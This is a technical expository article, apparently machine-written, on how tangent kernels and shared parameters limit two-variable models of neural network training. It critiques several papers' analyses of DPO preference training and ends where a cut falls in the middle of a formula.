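# Two-variable models of neural network training: where they predict real networks and where they mislead

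## How one training step changes a network's outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It combines an input, such as an image or text turned into numbers, with these parameters to produce outputs. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are useful. A language model may have billions of parameters and tens of thousands of outputs at every word, and nearly all the outputs depend on the same parameters.

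Training a network changes too many quantities to follow by eye, so researchers often explain it with a two-variable model. Such a model tracks only two quantities, such as the probabilities of a good answer and a bad one, and assumes that their changes depend on nothing else. Training can then be drawn as a downhill path on a plane whose axes are the two quantities. These models have predicted some real training runs well and others badly. To understand why, one needs to know how a single training step changes outputs that share parameters.

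### Loss, logits and preference pairs

The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training data. Its gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone increases. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

A network that chooses among options first gives each option a raw score, its logit. The options might be the ten digits, or, in a language model, the tokens (words and word pieces) that could come next. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

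$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Developers first train a language model on a lot of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Some of this data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. One method that uses them, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to increase the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's, relative to the same difference under a reference model. For each pair, the loss depends on the network only through these two log-probabilities, which makes a two-variable model tempting.

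### The chain rule and the tangent kernel

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters and $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ for the outputs of interest, which may be several logits for one input or one output for several inputs. Let $J$ be the table whose row $i$ lists how fast $u_i$ changes with each parameter. Suppose the loss depends on the parameters only through $u$, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises with $u_i$. By the chain rule the gradient over the parameters is $J^\top g$, so one step of gradient descent changes them by

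$$\Delta\theta = -\eta J^\top g .$$

A small change in the parameters changes the outputs by about $J\,\Delta\theta$. Putting the two together gives

$$\Delta u \approx -\eta\, J J^\top g = -\eta\, K g .$$

The tangent kernel is the matrix $K = JJ^\top$, whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the parameter gradients of outputs $i$ and $j$. The diagonal entries measure how much a push on one output moves that output, and the off-diagonal entries, called the coupling, measure how much it moves the others.

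The name comes from a 2018 theory of infinitely wide networks, in which $K$ stays constant during training, but the formula applies at any width. The network must be differentiable, and the step must be small because the formula omits terms that grow with the square of $\eta$. The formula is exact under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. It also extends to optimizers that rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. For these, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, insert a matrix $M$ to get $JMJ^\top$.

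A linear model with two parameters is enough to show the coupling at work. Its output is the inner product of the parameters with the input's features. Take two inputs with features $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The parameter gradient of each output is just the feature vector, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A training step on only the first output adds 0.1 to the first parameter. This raises the first output by 0.1 and the second by 0.08, even though the loss does not include the second output.

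Now suppose the loss pushes the first output up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.15. The first output gains 0.1 from its own push but loses 0.12 through the coupling, so it falls by 0.02, whereas a model without coupling would predict a rise of 0.1. The second output falls by 0.07. The loss still improves because the gap between the outputs widens by 0.05.

### The version for log-probabilities

Researchers who study classifiers and language models usually track log-probabilities, which adds a softmax to the calculation. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, consider one step of training on an input $x_u$ with label $y_u$, and the resulting change in the log-probabilities $\log \pi$ of every option on another input $x_o$:

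$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the training input. For the usual cross-entropy loss, minus the log-probability of the correct label, $G$ equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the correct label and zeros elsewhere. $K$ is the part of the tangent kernel that links the logits of the two inputs, a $V \times V$ matrix when there are $V$ options. $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$ comes from the softmax. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the formula by applying the chain rule twice, once from the parameters to the training loss and once from the parameters to the outputs. It notes that the remainder is negligible for small learning rates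 as long as the gradients stay bounded, which practitioners often enforce by clipping them.

The softmax factor makes probabilities interact even when the logits are independent. Suppose three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first is correct, the learning rate is 0.1, and each logit is a separate trainable parameter (a free-logit model, where $K$ is the identity). The logits change by 0.05, −0.03 and −0.02. Their probability-weighted average is 0.012, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes of 0.038, −0.042 and −0.032. *F-GRPO* (2026) explains, for groups of options, that a probability can change while its own logit stays fixed, because probability mass has moved elsewhere. A model that treats two probabilities as independent therefore omits this effect as well as the coupling through parameters.

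Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability the network gives to "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, and hardly changes its outputs for images that look different. For a language model, the formula has the same form, with one term for each token of the training answer, and the kernel depends on the answers as well as the prompts. The formula covers only one step. To add up many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, which has to be checked by measuring the particular network.

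### What a two-variable model leaves out

A two-variable model in output coordinates treats two outputs as if they were the things being trained. Its equations are

$$\Delta u_1 = -\eta\, g_1, \qquad \Delta u_2 = -\eta\, g_2 .$$

The two-variable model replaces the kernel $K$ in $\Delta u \approx -\eta K g$ with the identity on two outputs and ignores all the others. Each of the two outputs responds only to its own entry of $g$, both respond equally strongly, and the strength of the response stays fixed during training.

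How close a real kernel is to diagonal depends on the network. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) measured the kernel of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, under a method that takes one training step per test image and adjusts only a short learned prompt. Over 96 logits, 96% of the kernel's Frobenius mass (a measure of the total size of its entries) lay off the diagonal. Logits moved in the direction the loss pushed them 61.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Strong coupling is unsurprising here because the method trains only 2,048 numbers, all shared by every class. A network with more trainable parameters might have a kernel closer to diagonal.

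Sometimes a single factor can correct the simple model. In the linear example, equal and opposite pushes of 0.1 move the outputs by 0.02 and −0.02. The gap changes as it would with no coupling, but five times more slowly, so dividing the simple model's learning rate by five corrects its prediction. This works because the gap direction $(1, -1)$ is an eigenvector of $K$, so a push along it moves the outputs only along that direction.

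Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show what happens when that condition fails. They train language models on multiple-choice questions without an answer key, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often, until it settles on one answer to each question. In a model with a separate logit for each answer, the outcome follows from the initial gap between the two leading answers and a single effective step size. In a network, updates to the trailing answers also change that gap. This effect vanishes exactly when the gap direction is an eigenvector of the kernel, after removing shifts common to all logits. With only two possible answers, there are no trailing answers to cause it, but these questions had more. In runs with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, the formula with a single step size fitted the outcomes only after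 the researchers multiplied that step size by 12 to 40. A simulation using the whole kernel, frozen at its value before training, predicted the winning answers without any fitted constant.

The choice of output coordinates matters too. In a toy problem with three classes, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) reports that, for the same network and training, the kernel stays constant when computed for the logits but changes when computed for the probabilities. A model with constant coefficients could therefore be accurate for the logits and wrong for the probabilities.

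### When a few variables are enough

A chosen set of variables has closure when their rates of change depend only on those variables. If two networks have the same values for these variables, the values must change in the same way in both, whatever the networks' other differences.

Wang and colleagues give a minimal example in which no equation in the output alone can describe training. A network multiplies two weights, $a$ and $w$, to produce an output $q = aw$, and the target is 2. One copy starts at $a = w = 1$ and the other at $a = 2$, $w = 1/2$, so both start with output 1 and the same loss. The kernel, $a^2 + w^2$, is 2 for the first copy and 4.25 for the second, and under gradient flow their outputs start to rise at rates of 2 and 4.25.

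Their first theorem generalises this by showing that the kernel is a function of the outputs if and only if any two parameter settings with equal outputs have equal kernels. A second theorem shows that, for any set of summary variables, an exact reduced equation exists if and only if all parameter settings with the same summary values also have the same rates of change for those values. In the example, tracking the kernel as well as the output restores closure, but the network has only two weights, so this does not reduce the number of variables.

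During gradient flow, the difference $a^2 - w^2$ stays constant. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) uses conserved quantities of this sort to rewrite the kernel. If the initial difference $\lambda$ is known, the kernel equals $\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4q^2}$ at every later moment, so a single equation in $q$ predicts the whole run. This equation still differs from the one that replaces the kernel with the identity.

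This trick rarely works for larger networks. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) considers products of two wide matrices and examines whether, from one fixed start, the kernel depends only on the product for every possible loss. With generic random starting values, the probability of this is one if the product is a single number and zero otherwise. This condition is strict, and Tao leaves open the possibility that a reduced model might be approximately right, or exact for one particular loss.

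Well-chosen summaries can also track a network's outputs closely. Wang and colleagues train a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters on three inputs and follow 15 averages over groups of neurons. These averages obey a closed set of equations and reproduce the outputs to about $10^{-13}$, while a model with the kernel frozen at its initial value drifts away. The reduction holds only while no neuron switches on or off at any of the three inputs, and the run was short. The 15 averages also determine the outputs only at those inputs. Recovering the function at every input would require at least two-thirds as many summaries as parameters.

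The third theorem concerns how a reduction behaves as the network grows. To count as coarse-graining, the reduction must keep a fixed number of summaries, and its equations must approach a limit. If the starting summaries are off by $\delta$ and the equations by $\epsilon$, the error up to time $T$ is at most $e^{LT}(\delta + T\epsilon)$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the equations are to their inputs. In the worst case, small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

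Other reductions become exact only in a limit. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) derives closed equations for a few summary statistics of an image-type network in the limit where the input dimension and the number of training steps grow together. It compares these equations with simulations at input dimension 1,000.

*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training depends on more variables than the loss does. The paper studies attention, the component of language models that relates tokens to one another through large matrices. In its high-dimensional limit, the loss depends on finitely many averages of those matrices. If one trains an attention matrix directly, the current values of a finite set of averages are enough to predict how those averages change.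 If one writes the matrix as a product of factors and trains the factors, this no longer holds, because changes in second-order averages depend on third-order ones, changes in third-order averages depend on fourth-order ones, and so on without end. Cutting off this chain gives an approximation whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of orders kept, so a finite model can still be very accurate. The DPO loss on a preference pair depends on two numbers, but whether those two are enough to predict their own changes during training is a separate question about the parameters.

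### Simplifying outputs and simplifying parameters

Researchers use small models because they can solve them with pen and paper, plot the whole course of training on one page, and test a definite prediction against a real training run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares these models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve and use to build intuition about systems nobody can solve.

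A two-variable model can simplify either a network's outputs or its parameters. The first kind applies gradient descent directly to a couple of probabilities or logits. The second is a small network, where gradient descent changes a few weights and the outputs change as a result. Both kinds may be plotted in a plane, but only the second can show what happens when outputs share parameters.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) contains an example with two parameters. The probability of action one at input $x$ is the logistic function of $ax + b$, starting from $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Training takes place only at $x = 1$, towards a target that doubles the logit there from 1 to 2. Both parameters receive the same gradient, so they increase by the same amount, to $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$. This also changes the logit at $x = -0.1$ from −0.1 to 0.35, which switches the more probable action there. A model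 that tracked only the output at $x = 1$ would describe the change at that input perfectly but miss the switch at $x = -0.1$.

Deep linear networks are a similar simplification, dropping the nonlinear operations but keeping several layers of weights. They predict that training learns the strongest patterns in the data first, which Simon and colleagues say resembles the behaviour of ordinary networks. Linearized networks keep the nonlinear response to the input but make the outputs linear in the parameters, which freezes the tangent kernel. They retain coupling but have no feature learning, meaning that their internal representations do not change during training. Simon and colleagues note that linearized networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

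A two-variable model of a network's parameters can come with a bound on its error. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) reduces a linear network to two weights and solves for where they settle. It then bounds the distance between the reduced model's path and the exact one over successive stretches of training. The reduced model keeps the linear terms exactly, so the error comes only from the cubic terms.

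## The two-probability model of preference training

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It was designed to replace a longer procedure in which developers train a reward model to score answers as people would, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores.

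Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer. Each is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so for a long answer it is tiny. Let $\pi_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l^{\text{ref}}$ be the same probabilities under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model from just before DPO. The loss for one pair is

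$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w^{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi_l}{\pi_l^{\text{ref}}},$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1. The quantity $m$ is the margin. If training starts at the reference model, every pair begins with margin 0 and loss $\log 2$, about 0.69.

The gradient over the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_w - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l\big).$$

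A single weight, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, multiplies both log-probability gradients. It is large when the model has moved towards the rejected answer and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues describe the update as raising the preferred answer's likelihood and lowering the rejected one's. Each term would have its described effect if applied alone, but a training step applies both to the same parameters.

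### Feng and colleagues' analysis

*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain two complaints about DPO. Users had found that it teaches models to avoid bad answers better than it teaches them to give good ones, and that it works poorly after weak supervised fine-tuning (the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers).

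Their two variables are the answers' probabilities divided by their reference values, $x_1 = \pi_w/\pi_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $x_2 = \pi_l/\pi_l^{\text{ref}}$. Since $e^{\beta m} = (x_1/x_2)^\beta$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{\!\beta}\right).$$

Differentiating with respect to each variable while holding the other fixed gives

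$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{s}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = \frac{s}{x_2}, \qquad \text{where } s = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \frac{\beta}{1 + (x_1/x_2)^\beta}.$$

Here $s$ is the shared weight from the parameter gradient, rewritten in the new variables. Apart from their signs, the two derivatives differ only in that one divides $s$ by $x_1$ and the other by $x_2$. The ratio of their sizes is therefore

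$$\left|\frac{\partial L/\partial x_1}{\partial L/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

If the preferred answer's probability is 1.2 times its reference value and the rejected answer's is 0.6 times its own, the ratio is one half. Feng and colleagues interpret this ratio as the rate at which $x_1$ rises relative to the rate at which $x_2$ falls. They conclude that DPO suppresses rejected answers faster than it promotes preferred ones, and that it almost stops promoting the preferred answer as $x_2$ approaches zero.

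The paper includes no experiments, leaving them for later work. The ratio is also 1 at the start of training, where $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the imbalance can develop only during training. To show that the ratio stays below 1, the paper assumes that $x_1$ rises above 1 and $x_2$ falls below it, but whether the preferred answer's probability rises is part of what needs explaining. A weaker assumption is enough, because the ratio is below 1 whenever the margin is positive, that is, whenever the pair's loss is below its starting value. But the margin can also be positive when both probabilities have fallen, so the preferred answer's probability may be falling rather than rising slowly.

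Taken literally, the model makes a stronger prediction than the one in the paper. Under gradient flow on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the product $x_1\,\dot x_1$ equals the shared weight and $x_2\,\dot x_2$ equals minus the shared weight. Their sum is zero, so $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ keeps its starting value of 2. Training moves along a circle from $(1, 1)$ towards $(\sqrt2, 0)$, so the preferred answer's probability can never rise more than about 41% above its reference value.

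To explain why training depends on the starting model, Feng and colleagues plot the loss over the plane of the two probabilities, with arrows showing the direction of descent. Where the preferred answer is unlikely and the rejected one is likely, the arrows point mainly towards raising the preferred answer's probability. Where both are likely, the arrows are short and training is slow. Where the rejected answer is already unlikely, the arrows point mainly towards lowering its probability further. A model that is in a bad part of this plane after supervised fine-tuning should therefore learn poorly.

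In the figure, they set both reference probabilities to 1, so the axes show plain probabilities. They argue that the true values would only stretch or compress the figure, but stretching an axis changes the direction of steepest descent. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the axes, every run that begins at its reference model starts at $(1,1)$ with derivatives of equal magnitude, whatever the quality of the earlier fine-tuning. With plain probabilities, the magnitudes start in the ratio $\pi_l^{\text{ref}}/\pi_w^{\text{ref}}$, which can be any positive number. The predicted dependence on the starting position therefore comes from the choice of axes.

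The starting probabilities still matter in another way. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), they determine the size of the changes in probability, while the similarity of the two log-probability gradients determines their direction. The effect on size follows from arithmetic, since a 10% rise adds 0.05 to a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 to a probability of 0.01.

### The same loss in other coordinates

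Now take the log-probabilities $u_w = \log \pi_w$ and $u_l = \log \pi_l$ as the variables. The margin is $u_w - u_l$ plus a constant, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_l} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite throughout training, so the imbalance disappears. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists these derivatives for thirteen preference losses. DPO is one of four for which the two derivatives are equal in size. Some of the others have derivatives of unequal size. SimPO, for example, divides each derivative by the length of the corresponding answer.

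*DPO Demo*, a teaching page hosted by Oakland University, uses a single trainable number for the log-probability of each whole answer. Each training step then multiplies the preferred answer's probability by some factor and divides the rejected answer's probability by the same factor. The probabilities can add up to more than one, which is also a defect of the model in $x_1$ and $x_2$.

A free-logit model avoids this defect. Suppose that both answers are single tokens, with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$, and that every token has its own trainable logit. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, since the softmax's denominator cancels. The loss therefore pushes only two logits, and a step changes them by $+C$ and $-C$, where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. The probability-weighted average logit change is $C(p_w - p_l)$. Subtracting it from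 each logit's own change gives, for a small step,

$$\Delta \log p_w = C\,(1 - p_w + p_l), \qquad \Delta \log p_l = -C\,(1 + p_w - p_l).$$

Since $p_w$ is at most 1, the change in the preferred answer's log-probability is never negative. This also holds for larger steps, because the step multiplies the preferred token's unnormalized weight by $e^{C}$ and the softmax's denominator by a weighted average of $e^{C}$, $e^{-C}$ and 1, which cannot exceed $e^{C}$. So DPO cannot lower the preferred answer's probability in a free-logit model of one pair.

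Real language models break this rule. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models on one prompt with single-token answers, and the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. The softmax alone cannot cause this drop, so it must come from the parameters that the logits share.

The free-logit model contains a mild version of the imbalance that Feng and colleagues describe. With $p_w = 0.5$ and $p_l = 0.1$, the preferred log-probability rises by $0.6C$ while the rejected one falls by $1.4C$, because a likely answer has less room to grow. The imbalance reverses when the rejected answer is more likely than the preferred one.

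The table compares four versions of the model at this point, assuming reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. In each version, gradient descent directly updates the listed variables.

| Variables treated as trainable | Rise in preferred probability per 0.01 fall in rejected probability |
|---|---|
| Plain probabilities | 0.002 |
| Probabilities divided by reference values | 0.008 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.050 |
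| Free logits | 0.021 |

In the top two rows, the rejected answer's probability falls faster than the preferred answer's rises, and in the bottom two it falls more slowly. The loss and the current probabilities are the same in every row.

### Why a gradient needs a distance

Gradient descent makes the small change that lowers the loss most per unit of distance. The DPO loss determines how much each change lowers the loss, but not how to measure distance. If distance is the difference in probability, going from 0.50 to 0.51 is as far as going from 0.01 to 0.02. If it is the difference in log-probability, going from 0.01 to 0.02 is 35 times as far.

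A network settles the matter because training moves its parameters, and ordinary gradient descent measures distance between parameter settings. The tangent kernel translates this into movements of the outputs. Treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as trainable is equivalent to assuming that the kernel for the two log-probabilities is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1/x_1^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no coupling, and its lower-right entry grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes unlikely. Once that answer has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability, its log-probability would have to be 10,000 times as easy to move as at the start. But with a softmax output, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a squared length of at most 2, however unlikely the token. Any growth beyond that would have to come from the logits becoming more sensitive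 to the parameters.

Some researchers have inferred from the large derivative that the parameter updates are also large. *InfoPO* (2025) writes the rejected answer's part of the gradient as $\nabla_\theta \pi_l / \pi_l$ and concludes that its size becomes extreme as $\pi_l$ approaches zero. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise infers that updates are stronger for answers whose probability is already low. But the numerator shrinks along with the denominator, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_l = \pi_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l$. Suppose a token has its own logit and a probability of one in a million. The derivative of its probability with respect to that logit is also about one in a million, so the quotient is about 1. Meanwhile, the shared weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ goes to zero as the margin grows, so the parameter updates shrink.

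### The 3D-properties paper

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-variable analysis and tests it on networks. The name stands for three effects the paper attributes to DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing rejected answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the training data. The paper differentiates the loss with respect to plain probabilities, so the ratio of the preferred answer's derivative to the rejected one's has magnitude $\pi_l/\pi_w$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the rejected answer's derivative goes to infinity and the preferred answer's goes to zero as $\pi_l$ approaches zero.

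These derivatives cannot explain dispersion. The derivative with respect to $\pi_w$ is always negative, so descent in these coordinates always raises the preferred answer's probability. Yan and colleagues attribute its fall in practice to the tokens and patterns that the two answers often share. That explanation is plausible, but it relies on coupling between the two probabilities, which the two-variable model leaves out.

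Their toy model already has coupling, because its prompts and responses share weights. It is a three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Each preferred and rejected response started at 0.12. During DPO, the preferred responses first gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the preferred responses declined too, while the two responses that never appeared in the training pairs gained. By the argument above, a table with a separate logit for every prompt and response could not have produced this decline in the preferred responses, so the shared weights must have caused it.

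Yan and colleagues infer the cause from their plot of the derivatives. The derivative with respect to the rejected responses' probability rises on an axis that reaches $10^{38}$, while the probability itself falls on an axis that reaches $10^{-38}$. Weight changes proportional to that derivative alone would have wrecked the network, but training continued because the chain rule multiplies the derivative by the gradient of the probability, which was shrinking at the same time.

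Yan and colleagues come close to making this point in an appendix, where they work out the derivatives with respect to the logits of individual tokens and find that those from the preferred and rejected answers are on the same scale. They accept that DPO may not make the gradient unstable for a single token, but maintain that the three effects still operate on whole sequences. But a sequence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, and adding terms of similar size cannot bring back a factor of $1/\pi_l$.

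The paper also argues that training a reward model avoids the problem, because the derivatives with respect to the two rewards are balanced. But DPO uses the same loss function, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi^{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward, and its derivatives with respect to that quantity are balanced too. They look unbalanced in the paper only because it differentiates DPO's loss with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Yan and colleagues did find that a reward model's accuracy fluctuated less during training than DPO's, but this argument does not explain the difference.

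The language-model experiments used Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. The experiments varied the source of the answers. Preferred answers came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset's own solutions, and rejected answers came from either that same model or a weaker one, Qwen-7B. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token over training.

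| Source of preferred / rejected answer | 13B: preferred | 13B: rejected | 33B: preferred | 33B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The rejected answer moved further than the preferred one in seven of the eight runs, as Feng and colleagues and Yan and colleagues would both expect. In the remaining run, the 33B model with dataset solutions, the preferred answer moved twice as far. Its gain of 0.158 per token is also more than the circle allows for any answer of three or more tokens. The circle limits the increase in an answer's probability to 41%, which adds only 0.35 to its log-probability.

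The version of the model that uses plain probabilities does no better. In the second row of the table, the preferred answers started out much less likely per token than the rejected ones, so they should have moved more if the answers had similar lengths. They did in the 33B model, but in the 13B model they moved only a sixth as far as the rejected ones. When both answers came from Baichuan2, both became slightly less likely, which cannot happen in either version of the two-variable model.

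These last runs also gave the best results. The share of full-mark solutions rose from 32.2% to 37.1% for the 13B model and from 44.5% to 47.5% for the 33B model. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to the slow decline in the rejected answers' probability. The four datasets also differ in the style and quality of their answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the slow decline.

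Another plot, from training on Baichuan2's own answers, shows the derivative for rejected answers growing while the one for preferred answers hardly changes. But these derivatives are with respect to probabilities, and the formula makes the one for rejected answers large whenever $\pi_l$ is small. The plot therefore confirms that the rejected answers became less likely, but it doesn't show how large the gradients on the parameters were.

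The paper's proposed remedy does change that push. It replaces $\beta$ with a separate constant for each answer and makes the rejected answer's constant smaller, which weakens that answer's term in the parameter gradient in any coordinates. With constants of 0.1 for the preferred answer and 0.08 for the rejected one, the share of full-mark solutions rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on the paper's main mathematics test and from 80.2% to 81.2% on a second test.

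### Answer length

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) use the ratio in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* to explain why models often become wordier after DPO. They also work with plain probabilities, so the ratio is $\pi_l/\pi_w$ and depends strongly on length, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If the preferred answer is longer, its probability is usually smaller and the ratio is above 1, so DPO should mainly raise the preferred answer's probability. If the rejected answer is longer, DPO should mainly lower the rejected answer's probability, which does not by itself make the model favour short answers. They argue that these effects together lengthen the model's output.

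The prediction about length was mostly correct. Liu and colleagues trained six models and measured their average answer length on two benchmarks. DPO lengthened the answers in eleven of the twelve comparisons. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, the average rose from 326 to 393 tokens.

The supposed cause is implausibly large, however. When the preferred answer was longer, dropping its extra tokens raised this model's average log-probability gap by 18.37. In plain-probability coordinates, those tokens alone would change the relative speed of the two answers by a factor of nearly a hundred million. The movements Yan and colleagues measured in their models mostly differ by factors of one to six, and at most by a factor of about 150.

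Training could also make outputs longer without any factor of $1/\pi$. A long answer's log-probability is a sum over more tokens, so its gradient has more terms and will often be larger. Other researchers attribute the longer outputs to the data, in which preferred answers tend to be longer.

Liu and colleagues' correction fits this account as well as it fits their own. They multiply the log-probabilities of the tokens beyond the shorter answer's length by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which reduces those tokens' contribution to the parameter gradient. Models trained this way gave shorter answers than models trained with DPO in all twelve comparisons, and the average for Llama3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 308 tokens. These results show that the extra tokens affect answer length, but not that they do so through the probability ratio.

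### The role of rejected answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answers limits how well DPO can do, while the quality of the rejected ones is often less important. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect if DPO taught models mainly what to avoid. The rejected answer's probability could still fall faster, since a probability can fall quickly and have little effect on what the model writes. But the finding weakens the inference that, because it falls faster, the model learns mostly from rejected answers.

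*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the DPO loss as a contour map over the two probabilities, with reference values of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss approaches its minimum wherever the rejected probability approaches zero, as long as the preferred probability stays above zero. This is true in any coordinates, because relabelling the axes does not change which pairs of probabilities have low loss. DPO can therefore get close to its minimum loss without making the preferred answer likely, though the map does not show which route training will take.

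Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of a preference dataset. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell, the rejected one more sharply. The researchers present this as consistent with their argument that the steepness of the logarithm near zero lets the rejected answer dominate. The contour map allows this outcome, but gradient descent on its two probabilities would have raised the preferred answer's probability, so the steepness cannot be why it fell.

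Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces $\pi_l$ in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_l + (1-\lambda)\pi_l^{\text{ref}}$. However unlikely the rejected answer becomes, the mixture stays above $(1-\lambda)\pi_l^{\text{ref}}$, so the loss can keep falling only if $\pi_w$ rises. If the loss on a single pair never increases, $\pi_w$ stays at or above $(1-\lambda)\pi_w^{\text{ref}}$. The proof uses only the values of the loss, so this bound holds in every coordinate system and for networks with shared parameters.

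The mixture also changes the balance of the pushes on the log-probabilities. The push on the rejected answer is now the push on the preferred answer multiplied by

$$\frac{\lambda\pi_l}{\lambda\pi_l + (1-\lambda)\pi_l^{\text{ref}}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor is one half at the start and goes to zero as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. Under DPO the two pushes are equal, so whether the preferred answer's probability rises depends on how strongly each push moves its own answer and how much of it reaches the other answer through the shared parameters. In the Qwen run, the preferred answer's probability rose under Bounded-DPO. On an instruction-following test, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 against DPO's 25.25, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

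## How shared parameters couple the preferred and rejected answers

DPO pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal weight. Both pushes change the same parameters, so each also changes the other answer's log-probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this effect gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-Based Language Model Alignment*, and work out when it makes both answers more likely or both less likely.

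### The two-by-two kernel

Let $a = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_w$ and $b = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_l$ be the parameter gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a single preference pair, one step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(a - b), \qquad C = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m).$$

A small change in the parameters moves each log-probability by the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$, so

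$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,(\|a\|^2 - a\cdot b), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,(a\cdot b - \|b\|^2).$$

This is the general formula $\Delta u \approx -\eta K g$ with the kernel

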